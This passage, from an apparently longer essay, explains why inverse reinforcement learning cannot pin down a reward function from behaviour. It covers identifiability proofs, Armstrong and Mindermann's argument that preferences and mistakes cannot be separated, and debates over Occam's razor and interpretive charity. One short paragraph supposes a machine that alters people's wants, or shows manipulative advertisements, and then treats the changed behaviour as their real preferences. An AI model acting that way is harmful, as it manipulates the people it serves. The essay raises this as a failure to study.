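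If both women choose perfectly, they go out and wait for the bus. If they are Boltzmann-rational with a noise scale of 1, they still behave alike, because their choices depend only on the gaps in value between actions at the same place. At home the gap is 0.62 for each, so each goes out 65 per cent of the time. At the stop the gap is 3.42, so each waits 97 per cent of the time. The soft Bellman equation would give different percentages, but they would still be the same for both women, because adding 10 to every value at the stop also adds 10 to the softened maximum there.

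Now the bus company changes the route so that the bus picks people up at the door and takes them straight to the café. For Maria, going out is now worth 18.0 and staying in 17.2. For Joan, going out is worth 9 and staying in 10, since she still loses the 9 but no longer gets to stand at the stop. If they choose perfectly, Maria goes to the café and Joan stays at home permanently. If they are Boltzmann-rational, Maria goes out 69 per cent of the time and Joan 27 per cent.

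The example depends on attaching Joan's 9 to the act of going out. If she instead hates arriving at the stop, the new route spares her that, and she rides to the café like Maria. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping based on the place the agent actually reaches leaves the best policies unchanged under any transition dynamics. But nobody could have learned from the old evenings whether Joan hates going out or arriving at the stop, because going out always led to the stop. It never led straight to the café, so the old evenings don't constrain the reward for that outcome at all.

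### How much unlimited data settle

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write down every reward function that fits a given policy, assuming an agent whose choices follow the soft Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a) = \sigma \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $v$ can be any function of the situation. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward function that leads to the observed policy $\pi$, and under that reward function $v(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$. The policy contains no information about which $v$ is right. Kang reports that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved the same result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

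The café example has five rewards to find, but the record gives only two independent numbers, how often she goes out and how often she waits. She has no choice to make in the café, so her behaviour there adds no information. That leaves three numbers free, one for each place. In general, there is one free number per situation, however many actions each situation offers.

This ambiguity does no harm if the observer only cares about the environment he has been watching. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes, and that the same holds for behaviour that follows the soft Bellman equation. Neither change affects the ranking of policies. A robot that mistook Joan's rewards for Maria's could therefore still plan Maria's evenings well, as long as the bus route stayed the same.

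An agent that always chooses perfectly reveals less about its preferences. If someone always goes to the café when she could also go to the cinema or stay at home, the observer knows her favourite but not whether she prefers the cinema to home, so he can't say where she will go if the café shuts. Skalse and Abate describe the set of reward functions that fit perfect behaviour. Each situation can have any value, provided the rewards make the best actions achieve exactly that value and every other action fall short of it, by any amount. They prove that, unless there is only one situation and two actions, some reward functions have exactly the same best actions but rank policies differently. Particular records can still settle the ranking. For example, if the café and the cinema tie for best, policies can be ranked by how seldom they keep her at home. When the agent breaks ties by habit and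 shows only one of several equally good actions, the observer can't even be sure which policies are optimal.

An agent who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more about her preferences than one who never makes any, because how often she makes each mistake indicates how bad it is by her own preferences. This is an advantage only if the observer is right about how she makes them.

### When the environment changes

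Economists have worried about changed environments at least since 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy does, so a model of the old rules predicts the effects of a new policy poorly. Cao and colleagues cite this as the reason for wanting the agent's actual rewards instead of any rewards that fit its behaviour. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. For any record of behaviour from one environment, they compare how the reward functions that fit it rank policies in another. If the transition dynamics differ at all, even slightly and in a single situation, some pairs of these reward functions are at a distance of 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The same is true if the discount factor differs at all, provided that the agent's actions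 affect what happens next.

Skalse and Abate use two examples to explain why such a tiny change can matter so much. The example for transition dynamics is a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right is equally likely to end up one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of those three moves. Another could give −1 for the move straight to the right and 2 for each of the diagonals, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, no behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish the two. Once the floor is dry, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, and it goes right under one reward function and left under the other. The change in the floor is large here, but with more extreme rewards a small change has the same effect.

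Shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at one discount factor can change it at another, as Joan's rewards illustrate. If her feelings about the journey are doubled, they contribute −18 for going out and 20 for being at the stop. At a discount factor of 0.9, she still behaves like Maria. At 0.8, the 20 is worth only 16 one step earlier, which no longer offsets the −18. Going out is then worth 4.4 to her and staying in is worth 5, so she stays in, while Maria still prefers to go out. At a discount factor of 0.89, even stronger feelings could produce a similar reversal.

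These worst-case theorems establish that a badly wrong candidate exists, but the most extreme candidates involve feelings about bus stops that nobody has. An observer who can rule out such rewards can infer more, and Skalse and Abate consider restricting the candidates in advance. If rewards may depend only on the place and the action, the observer can no longer move reward between outcomes, and their proof for changed dynamics no longer works. But Maria's and Joan's rewards already meet this restriction, and they still led to different behaviour under the new bus route. If only a single step in the environment carries any reward, potential shaping is ruled out too. Such restrictions help only when the agent's true reward function satisfies them, which the observer cannot confirm from behaviour.

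### A reward function that fits everything

In Cao and colleagues' formula, nothing prevents the observer from setting $v$ to zero everywhere. The reward for each action is then the noise scale times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it:

$$R(s,a) = \sigma \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

This *trivial estimator* is the reward function that GenPQR starts from, and it fits any record perfectly, even the record of something without preferences, such as a weathervane. Suppose that someone stays in nine evenings out of ten and the noise scale is 1. The trivial estimator gives staying in a reward of $\ln 0.9$, or −0.11, and going out a reward of $\ln 0.1$, or −2.30. These rewards imply that she dislikes both options, and dislikes going out more.

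The trivial estimator fails when it is used to forecast behaviour in a changed environment. The softened maximum over her two options is $\ln(0.9 + 0.1)$, which is zero, and it is zero in every other situation too because the probabilities of her options always sum to one. The future therefore contributes nothing to any decision, and changing where an action leads can't alter her predicted choice. Even if a bus took her to the door, or the café burned down, the forecast would still be that she stays in nine evenings out of ten. The estimator simply extrapolates her past behaviour in the form of a reward function. It is still useful for comparing policies within the old environment, where van der Laan and colleagues showed that it ranks them correctly.

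A good fit is therefore no evidence that an observer has found what an agent wants. If he scores candidate reward functions only by how well they reproduce the record, none can beat the trivial estimator. Some methods inadvertently come close to using that estimator. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy methods which weight whole histories by their total reward tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted, because they make the probability of an action depend only on its immediate reward. The discriminator in adversarial IRL also learns only the logarithm of the choice probability. Kang shows that an environment without chance and a reward that depends only on the situation are not enough to extract a reward from it. The situations must also be suitably connected and covered by the data, and training must reach its ideal end point. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity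 returns.

### Bringing in outside knowledge

The oldest remedy is the one that GenPQR uses, a reference action whose reward the observer knows in every situation. Economists call it an anchor, and Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's proof that it is enough. If the anchor has a reward of zero, the values of the situations must satisfy

$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_s)\, V(s') - \sigma \ln \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

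where $a_s$ is the anchor action in situation $s$. This equation has exactly one solution, and putting it in place of $v$ in Cao and colleagues' formula gives every reward. In Rust's study of the bus superintendent the anchor is replacing the engine, whose payoff the modeller specifies instead of estimating.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is fair as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose an observer knows that staying in is worth 1 to Joan and the café 2, and assumes that turning back at the stop is worth nothing. From her record he will reconstruct Maria's rewards exactly. They fit Joan's record perfectly, but he will use them to predict that she goes out 69 per cent of the time when the bus comes to the door, when the true figure is 27 per cent. To predict behaviour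 in a changed environment, the observer has to know the anchor's true value, and setting it to zero is as much a claim about that value as setting it to any other number.

Even when no rewards are known, the observer may have reason to expect a certain kind of reward function. Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because it arises at every step. They look for the explanation in which the rewards change the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending a stretch of time for as long as one unchanging reward function could explain the behaviour, and starts a new stretch when none can. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in reasonable computing time. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose among explanations, but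 the simplest one may be wrong if a person's preferences are complicated.

### Watching in more than one environment

An observer could tell Maria and Joan apart by waiting for a new bus route. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two environments is enough to recover that function, up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently. The behaviour in each environment is compatible with a set of reward functions, and the true one must be in both sets.

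A change of environment does not always distinguish two sets of preferences. Consider a third neighbour, Ruth, who gets 1 for staying in, −9 for going out, 1 for waiting at the stop, 10 for turning back and 3 for each step in the café. She behaves exactly like Maria on both the old route and the new one, so the change of route does not tell them apart. If the café also began sending its customers home after one step, Maria would go out just under half the time and Ruth almost never. An observer could recover each woman's rewards up to a constant from her behaviour on the old route, on the new one, and with both changes in place. The observer needs all three records because fixing five rewards up to a constant takes four independent numbers, and the old route supplies only two. Each of the other records adds just one, how often she goes out, because nobody visits the stop once going out leads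 straight to the café.

Even when the condition holds, if the two environments are very similar, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the inferred rewards. The observer also has to know how both environments work and assume that the agent wanted the same things in each. This last assumption may be the least plausible one if the agent is a person who has moved house or changed jobs.

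A deadline can give an observer some of the information that a second environment would. As the evening runs out, a person has less future to consider, so she acts differently at the same place early and late even though her wants haven't changed. These differences help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which they determine the reward function up to a constant. The café example meets these conditions with an evening that starts at home and lasts only three steps. The observer again needs outside knowledge, in this case what each place is worth to the person when the evening ends.

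Observing several experts can narrow down a reward function in the same way as observing one expert in several environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two experts with the same reward function, but different transition dynamics or discount factors, determine it up to a constant. The assumption of a shared reward function is more plausible for robots built to one specification than for two neighbours. The observer may also have to guess the discount factors, and a wrong guess can go unnoticed. For a small test problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that every pair of guesses led to a reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour and was unique up to a constant, but about 40 per cent of these reward functions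 did badly on new tasks. In the full versions of the test problems, only the true discount factors allowed a fit, so more varied evidence can expose a bad guess.

An experimenter with enough control over an agent's environment can create a useful change instead of waiting for one. Cao and colleagues describe work by Amin and Singh (2016), who showed that if a reward depends only on the situation, watching the agent in several suitably chosen environments determines everything about it except its scale and overall level. The scale remains unknown because Amin and Singh do not use noise in the agent's choices to measure it. The necessary control is easy to get with a simulated agent but hard to get with a commuter.

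### Keeping every answer that fits

An observer who has none of these advantages can report the whole set of compatible reward functions instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. The observer states an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward function stays in the set if, under it, every demonstrator's shortfall is within their limit. These conditions are linear, so a computer can handle them efficiently, and they require no formula for how the demonstrators choose.

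Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of compatible rewards. The set is guaranteed to shrink if her stated shortfall is smaller than the share of her discounted time that she spends on new combinations of situation and action, divided by the number of combinations already seen. (Kim and colleagues measure shortfalls with rewards scaled to add up to 1.) For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations and she spends half her time on new ones, a shortfall below 0.025 is enough. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which the errors of a maximum-entropy estimator and a ranking-based one stay fixed, even though the demonstrations are good enough to make the set's error arbitrarily small.

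The set always includes the reward function that gives the same amount to everything, however many demonstrators join. Including this total indifference accurately reflects what the demonstrations leave open, but a robot cannot act on the set without a further rule for choosing among its reward functions. The limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls also need some basis, since a limit set too low may exclude the true reward function.

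The set does show which questions can be answered from the record. By Skalse and Abate's criterion, behaviour is enough to answer a question if any two reward functions that would produce the same behaviour also lead to the same answer. Suppose the old route stays and a new charge makes going out worse by 7. For Maria, Joan and Ruth alike, going out would then be worth 9.2 and staying in 10, so all three would go out less than a third of the time. The charge subtracts the same amount from everyone's reward for going out and doesn't change the consequences of any action, so any shaping that separates their rewards still cancels out. The observer must know how many units of reward a pound is worth to make this forecast. Removing the option of turning back at the stop would also lead to the same forecast for all three.

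The bus company wants to know how often someone with Maria's record would go out if the bus came to the door. This question fails the criterion because the answer ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the value the observer assigns to waiting at the bus stop, unless the observer limits how high that value can be.

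## Telling preferences from mistakes

The observers in the last section knew exactly how the agent chose, including its mistakes. Nobody knows this about a real person. Suppose Helen walks to the café every evening. On Mondays it is shut, so she looks in at the window and walks home. Most people would say that she likes the café and keeps forgetting what day it is. That explanation combines a preference with a mistake, but observers see only her walks. If they assume nothing about how she chooses, her behaviour is consistent with any preferences at all.

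### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward function. $p$ is the behavioural model, which they call a planner. It takes any reward function and returns the policy she would follow if she had that reward function, so it contains all her good sense and all her biases. The pair is *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if

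$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. He would then be able to predict her perfectly and would have nothing left to learn by watching her.

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. This ambiguity is worse than the one in the last section, where a new bus route could help tell Maria from Joan because the observer knew how each turned rewards into choices. Without that knowledge, Maria's behaviour on the new route is just another part of the policy, and for any reward function some planner produces both her old behaviour and her new behaviour.

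Armstrong and Mindermann construct three extreme pairs, which they call degenerate. The table applies them to Helen, alongside the explanation most people would give.

| | Sensible | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for walking there, café open | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for walking there, café shut | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for staying at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
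| How she chooses | Takes the best action, but forgets Mondays | Walks there whatever the rewards | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| What a helper should do | Remind her on Mondays | Anything | Leave her alone | Keep her at home every evening |

The indifferent Helen has no preferences but still goes on her walks. The greedy Helen wants to do whatever she does, even standing outside a closed café, so she never makes a mistake. The anti-rational Helen goes on each walk because she hates it.

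The observer can also reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible split and pair the result with a planner that reverses the signs back before choosing. Under this split, Helen dislikes the open café, slightly enjoys finding it shut, and always picks what she believes to be the worst action. She still forgets that it shuts on Mondays, but that mistake now benefits her slightly. The two reversals cancel, so she walks to the café every evening, as she does under the other splits.

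All five Helens behave identically, so an observer can't use predictive accuracy to choose among them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point through what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers the problem far from solved, even under these assumptions. A more accurate model is usually a better one in machine learning, but a robot that copied a perfectly accurate model of Helen would walk to the café on Mondays too. To do better than she does, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that from the model's accuracy. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". He grants that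 simple error models have worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people choose fairly well, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### What a wrong split can cost

If every reward function remains possible, a robot acting on Helen's behalf can't guarantee a good result. Suppose it decides, for the next ten evenings, whether she goes to the café or stays in. One reward function gives 1 for an evening at the café and −1 for an evening at home, and another gives the reverse. If the robot sends her out on $k$ evenings, its total reward falls short of the best possible by $20 - 2k$ under the first function and by $2k$ under the second. These losses add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. The safest plan is five evenings out and five in, which loses 10 under either function, whereas sending her out every evening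 or keeping her in every evening could lose 20.

The same reasoning works in general. Write $V_R^\pi$ for the value of the robot's policy $\pi$ by the reward function $R$, and $V_R^*$ for the value of the best policy. The *regret* is the difference, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

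To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap between its best policy, worth $M$, and its worst, worth $m$. A policy worth $G$ has a regret of $M - G$. If we negate this reward function, the best policy is worth $-m$ and the same policy has a regret of $G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, the largest possible regret, so the larger of them is at least half of that. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for machines whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to human preferences by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted signal of her reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related bound, that no policy is guaranteed to lose less than half of the attainable value when the set of possible reward functions is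 rich enough.

This is a worst case, and few people would plan for it. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of the first candidate could send Helen out every evening and expect to lose only 0.2. But it could not have become that sure by watching her, because both candidates fit her behaviour equally well. Its confidence would have to come from what it assumed about her beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In their version, we cannot deduce what a person wants from what she does unless we assume something about her planner.

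### Why simplicity does not settle it

No-free-lunch theorems like this one are common in machine learning and seldom worry researchers, who usually answer them with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Occam's razor seems promising here too, because the theory that a woman hates cafés and always does what she hates sounds overcomplicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a thing. Suppose the shortest program for any split that fits everything Helen would do in any situation is a million bits long. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into a program for her policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate split, such as "ignore the rewards and do this" or "give 1 for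 doing this and 0 for anything else". If the extra instructions take a hundred bits in total, each degenerate split is at most a hundred bits longer than the shortest split. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so any split, including the sensible one, has about the same length as its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any programming language in which these instructions are short.

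Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the degenerate splits are simpler than the sensible one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the sensible split were the shortest, a degenerate split a hundred bits longer would have negligible probability. Their case against Occam's razor therefore also requires the sensible split to be much more complex than the simplest split, which they state as a conjecture. They can't prove it because they have no formal definition of "sensible" beyond agreement with human judgement, and a formal definition would come close to solving the whole problem.

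They support the conjecture with evidence about people. In a study by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible split between preferences and mistakes has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as a mistake also vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A split therefore contains information about whoever made it as well as about the person observed. People have also thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes.

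All these results depend on the programming language. One could easily invent a language in which the sensible split is the single character 0 and every other split is enormously long. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but for some pairs of languages that amount is as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann reasonably exclude such invented languages, since their designer would have needed to know the answer already. Yet people easily see that Helen forgets Mondays. Armstrong's explanation is that the split is simple only for someone who already has a human understanding of other minds. Writing that understanding into the language would be one way to supply the missing assumption.

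Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a measure that also counts running time barely penalises the greedy split if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Without that access, the planner would have to run the whole policy again for each action it considers. The indifferent split does not need these repeated runs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate splits, but an observer could then describe Helen as indifferent in half of her situations and greedy in the rest.

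### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the sensible split may well be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The proofs don't exclude this. Each degenerate split contains the policy, and the shortest way to write Helen's policy might be to state that she likes the café and has a bad memory, and then compute what she does. The indifferent split would then be slightly longer, because it would add a few instructions to this description.

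Kokotajlo also objects to the evidence for the conjecture. Human biases are complicated, but every compatible split has to produce human behaviour, which is complicated too. Researchers have long failed to find a procedure, but physicists have not finished their work either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide in physics. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as explaining the history of the universe by an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Kokotajlo says that if Armstrong and Mindermann's argument worked, it would count against Occam's razor everywhere.

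Armstrong answered that the physicists' task corresponds to working out Helen's policy, including what she would do in experiments that nobody runs. With unlimited data and reasoning, physicists could finish their task, but someone who knew Helen's entire policy would still have to decide what she wanted. He also argued that the sensible split contains more information than the policy, because it can be used to compute how far each of her choices falls short of the best in every situation. For the degenerate splits this shortfall is trivial, either zero everywhere or the same at every step. A program that yields both a policy and a long, irregular table of errors should be longer than a program for the policy alone. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy already computes her wants and errors, producing the table doesn't require a longer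 program. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought it less likely because nobody has yet found a simple way to infer errors from behaviour.

Kokotajlo is right about the logic. The conjecture is a claim about how people work, and it could be false. If brains stored wants separately from the processes that act on them, a short description of behaviour would probably make the same division. Kokotajlo doubts that brains are organised this way. He expects the simplest account of a person to have many parts, and he expects people to argue about which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct.

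This reply works less well against the negated split than against the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo points out that anyone can also add two cancelling minus signs to a scientific theory. But a physicist who used the altered theory would make the same predictions and come to no harm, while a helper who used Helen's negated split would keep her away from the open café. The extra signs may make the negated split longer to describe, and ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable than the original. But which split needs the extra signs depends on the language. Economists usually write of maximising utility, and control engineers of minimising cost. In a language whose basic operation is minimising, the split in which Helen always picks the worst option could be the shorter one.

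### What people assume about each other

The weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random excludes the negated split and the Helen who wants nothing. It does not exclude the greedy Helen, who gets what she wants every time. Readers of an earlier post by Armstrong proposed also assuming that the reward function is simple, since a reward for everything Helen happens to do is as complicated as her behaviour. But a simple liking for an evening walk to the café and back would explain her behaviour perfectly, and her Monday walks would no longer count as mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans warned of this error in their own example of a closed café. Even the weak assumption might be false in cases that matter. If people were unknowingly making the future worse than random actions would, an observer who assumed they did better than chance would conclude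 that they wanted a worse future. Armstrong replied to these readers that each added assumption removes some bad candidates but leaves many others, so anyone who keeps adding assumptions ends up specifying the preferences by hand.

The remaining candidates can be quite believable. Armstrong's *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* describes a bidder at a chocolate auction. The auctioneer mentions a random number first, and she bids €10 more if it is 60 and €10 less if it is 0. Without that adjustment, she bids €40 for milk chocolate, which he calls sweet, and €30 for dark, which he calls sour. She may prefer milk chocolate and be swayed by irrelevant numbers. She may prefer milk chocolate and enjoy naming a figure close to one she has just heard, in which case the €10 reflects a preference. Or she may prefer dark chocolate by €10, but hearing "sweet" raises her bid by €10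 and hearing "sour" lowers it by the same amount, which reverses the order. Armstrong lists six such combinations, all of which produce the same bids.

An experimenter could let her choose the number. If she enjoys paying a price that matches it, she should ask for 0 and pay less. If the number sways her against her will, she might ask for the price she already had in mind. Even then, an observer could still call her fully rational by assuming she also likes to name her true valuation when asked for a number. Armstrong argues that this explanation looks contrived only because we already assume a good deal about people, for example that they like having money and use it fairly sensibly.

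People read each other fairly well. They mostly agree about who is angry, and that being drunk impairs judgement. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it, which lets them step in to help. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

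*Poker example* describes a game in which Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, judge from his confidence that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. An onlooker would expect to find out by seeing how she responds when he flirts, or by asking her, although *Poker example* notes that people have strong reasons to lie about both sex and poker. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong grants that watching her in other situations would normally reveal which she wants. In theory, an agent could still want Bob but act in every situation like someone who wants money. We ignore this possibility because we can't imagine a human like that. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

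Agreement among people shows that they share assumptions, but doesn't show that those assumptions are true. *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* imagines an observer from a species whose members are sincere in public and when emotional. She sees people defer to the powerful and praise them in public but mock them in private, and concludes that the praise is sincere. When humans take her aside and calmly explain her error, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. One reader suggested that she pick facts people have reason to lie about and check which of their statements are true. Armstrong replied that psychologists who run such tests start with the same understanding of people as everyone else. She could still learn something from the test, since she could check where a man was last night without knowing what he wanted. But to use the results to infer what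 he wants, she would have to assume that he is honest about his wants in the same circumstances as he is about his whereabouts.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers had studied a more general version of this problem decades earlier. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asks how someone could start from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. These facts cover every particle in Karl's body, his history and what depends causally on what. Lewis's interpreter therefore knows far more than Helen's observer, but still needs principles to connect the facts to a mind. One principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. Another, *charity*, is that the interpreter should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires the interpreter would have in his place. Donald Davidson's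 version concentrates on belief. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, explains that anyone who successfully interprets a speaker by Davidson's method must find the speaker's beliefs largely true and largely like the interpreter's own.

Charity supplies the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacked. It rules out the anti-rational reading of Helen, because an interpreter who imagines himself in her place would not expect to dread the café and still go every night. Charity can also conflict with the demand for rationality. Helen looks most rational if she likes the walk, but an interpreter who would go only for the coffee will conclude that she forgot. Charity misleads him if her preferences differ from his. If she does love the walk, he will mistake that preference for forgetfulness and give her reminders she doesn't need.

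Davidson argues that nobody could count as having beliefs at all unless an interpreter could understand them charitably, so evidence can't refute the principle of charity. If he is right, the observer isn't missing a hidden fact about Helen, but there may be no single right answer either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the conclusion that no account of what someone means and believes can be uniquely correct. Armstrong similarly regards preferences as an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he compares this with Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of treating something as a rational agent in order to predict it. Successful prediction can justify treating Helen as an agent, but it gives no reason to choose one split over another when they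 all predict the same behaviour.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only being of his kind. Evidence about other people can also help us interpret Helen. If people often forget what day it is but rarely prefer shut cafés, that counts in favour of thinking she forgot the day rather than wanted a shut café. We still need assumptions, though, because we have to interpret other people's behaviour before we can use it as evidence.

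### Where the assumptions could come from

One proposal is to assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the usual model of approximately rational choice and argues for alternatives that account for these limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method includes such a limit by modelling people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. In this model, a person can fail because she didn't plan far enough, even though she wanted to succeed. Psychologists can measure memory and attention in tasks where they set the goal, which gives the assumption some independent support, provided that the people tested accept the goal. A more ambitious version would treat biases as the best use of limited resources in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard to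 carry out, and that it would credit people with evolution's goals, which are not their own.

Another proposal is to examine the agent's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs as models of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates the same chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in the hand they describe, but a reader can tell from the code which one models an Alice who wants money. This works only if labels in the code, such as "chance of winning", mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such labels.

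Even a complete description of an agent's mechanism can leave its preferences ambiguous. In his earlier post, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider operates a switch, then press a second button until the switch is operated again, and so on until it shuts off. Perhaps it prefers the first button and is coerced into pressing the second, or prefers the second and is freed to press it, or perhaps the switch changes its preference. A machine that could operate such switches in people would have a reason to choose the last explanation. If it counted the altered behaviour as evidence of real wants, it could satisfy people by giving them wants that were easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that showed people manipulative advertisements might conclude from their purchases that they really liked the products.

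Armstrong prefers to draw on the assumptions that people already use to interpret one another. A critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that extracting these assumptions from human brains is no easier than extracting the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but did not think the problem insoluble. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* outlines his plan, which starts from simple comparisons, such as that A is better than B, each tied to the picture of the world that the person had in mind at the time. The plan then combines these comparisons into a single utility function, giving priority to the person's preferences about their own preferences. Armstrong has also suggested that a machine with a good grasp of human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a body of psychological research as roughly true. That would save a great deal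 of work, but the machine would also adopt the psychologists' assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake.

Investigators could check some of these assumptions without first deciding what the person wants. For example, they could test Helen's memory to find out whether she knows what day it is when she leaves the house. It is harder to determine whether the bidder who names figures close to the last number she heard is showing a bias to correct or taking a pleasure to respect. Asking her may not settle it, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

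## Models of biased and noisy choosers, and what happens when they are wrong

To infer Helen's preferences, an observer has to assume something about how she chooses. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes are random and serious ones are rarer than minor ones. Helen's Monday walks to the shut café don't fit this model, because she makes the same mistake every week.

Suppose an evening at the open café is worth 1 to her, an evening at home 0 and a walk to the shut café −0.2, and her noise scale is 1. The Boltzmann formula then gives a 73 per cent chance that she goes out on an ordinary evening. If she remembered what day it was, she would go out on 45 per cent of Mondays, and an observer who converted that frequency back into a reward would get −0.2. His estimate might be off by about 0.3 after 50 Mondays but only about 0.1 after 500, because her random slips in opposite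 directions tend to cancel.

But Helen forgets, so she goes out on 73 per cent of Mondays too. The same calculation now gives a reward of 1, and the observer concludes that she likes the shut café as much as the open one. Watching her for longer only makes him more confident of this wrong answer, because his estimate settles more tightly around 1.

If someone keeps taking an action, the Boltzmann model can explain it only as something she values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking.

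Helen's mistake is a false belief about the day. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that we can infer preferences from choices only given assumptions about the chooser's beliefs. Setting out is evidence that Helen likes the open café if she thinks it is Tuesday, but evidence that she likes the walk if she knows it is Monday.

### Writing the bias into the model

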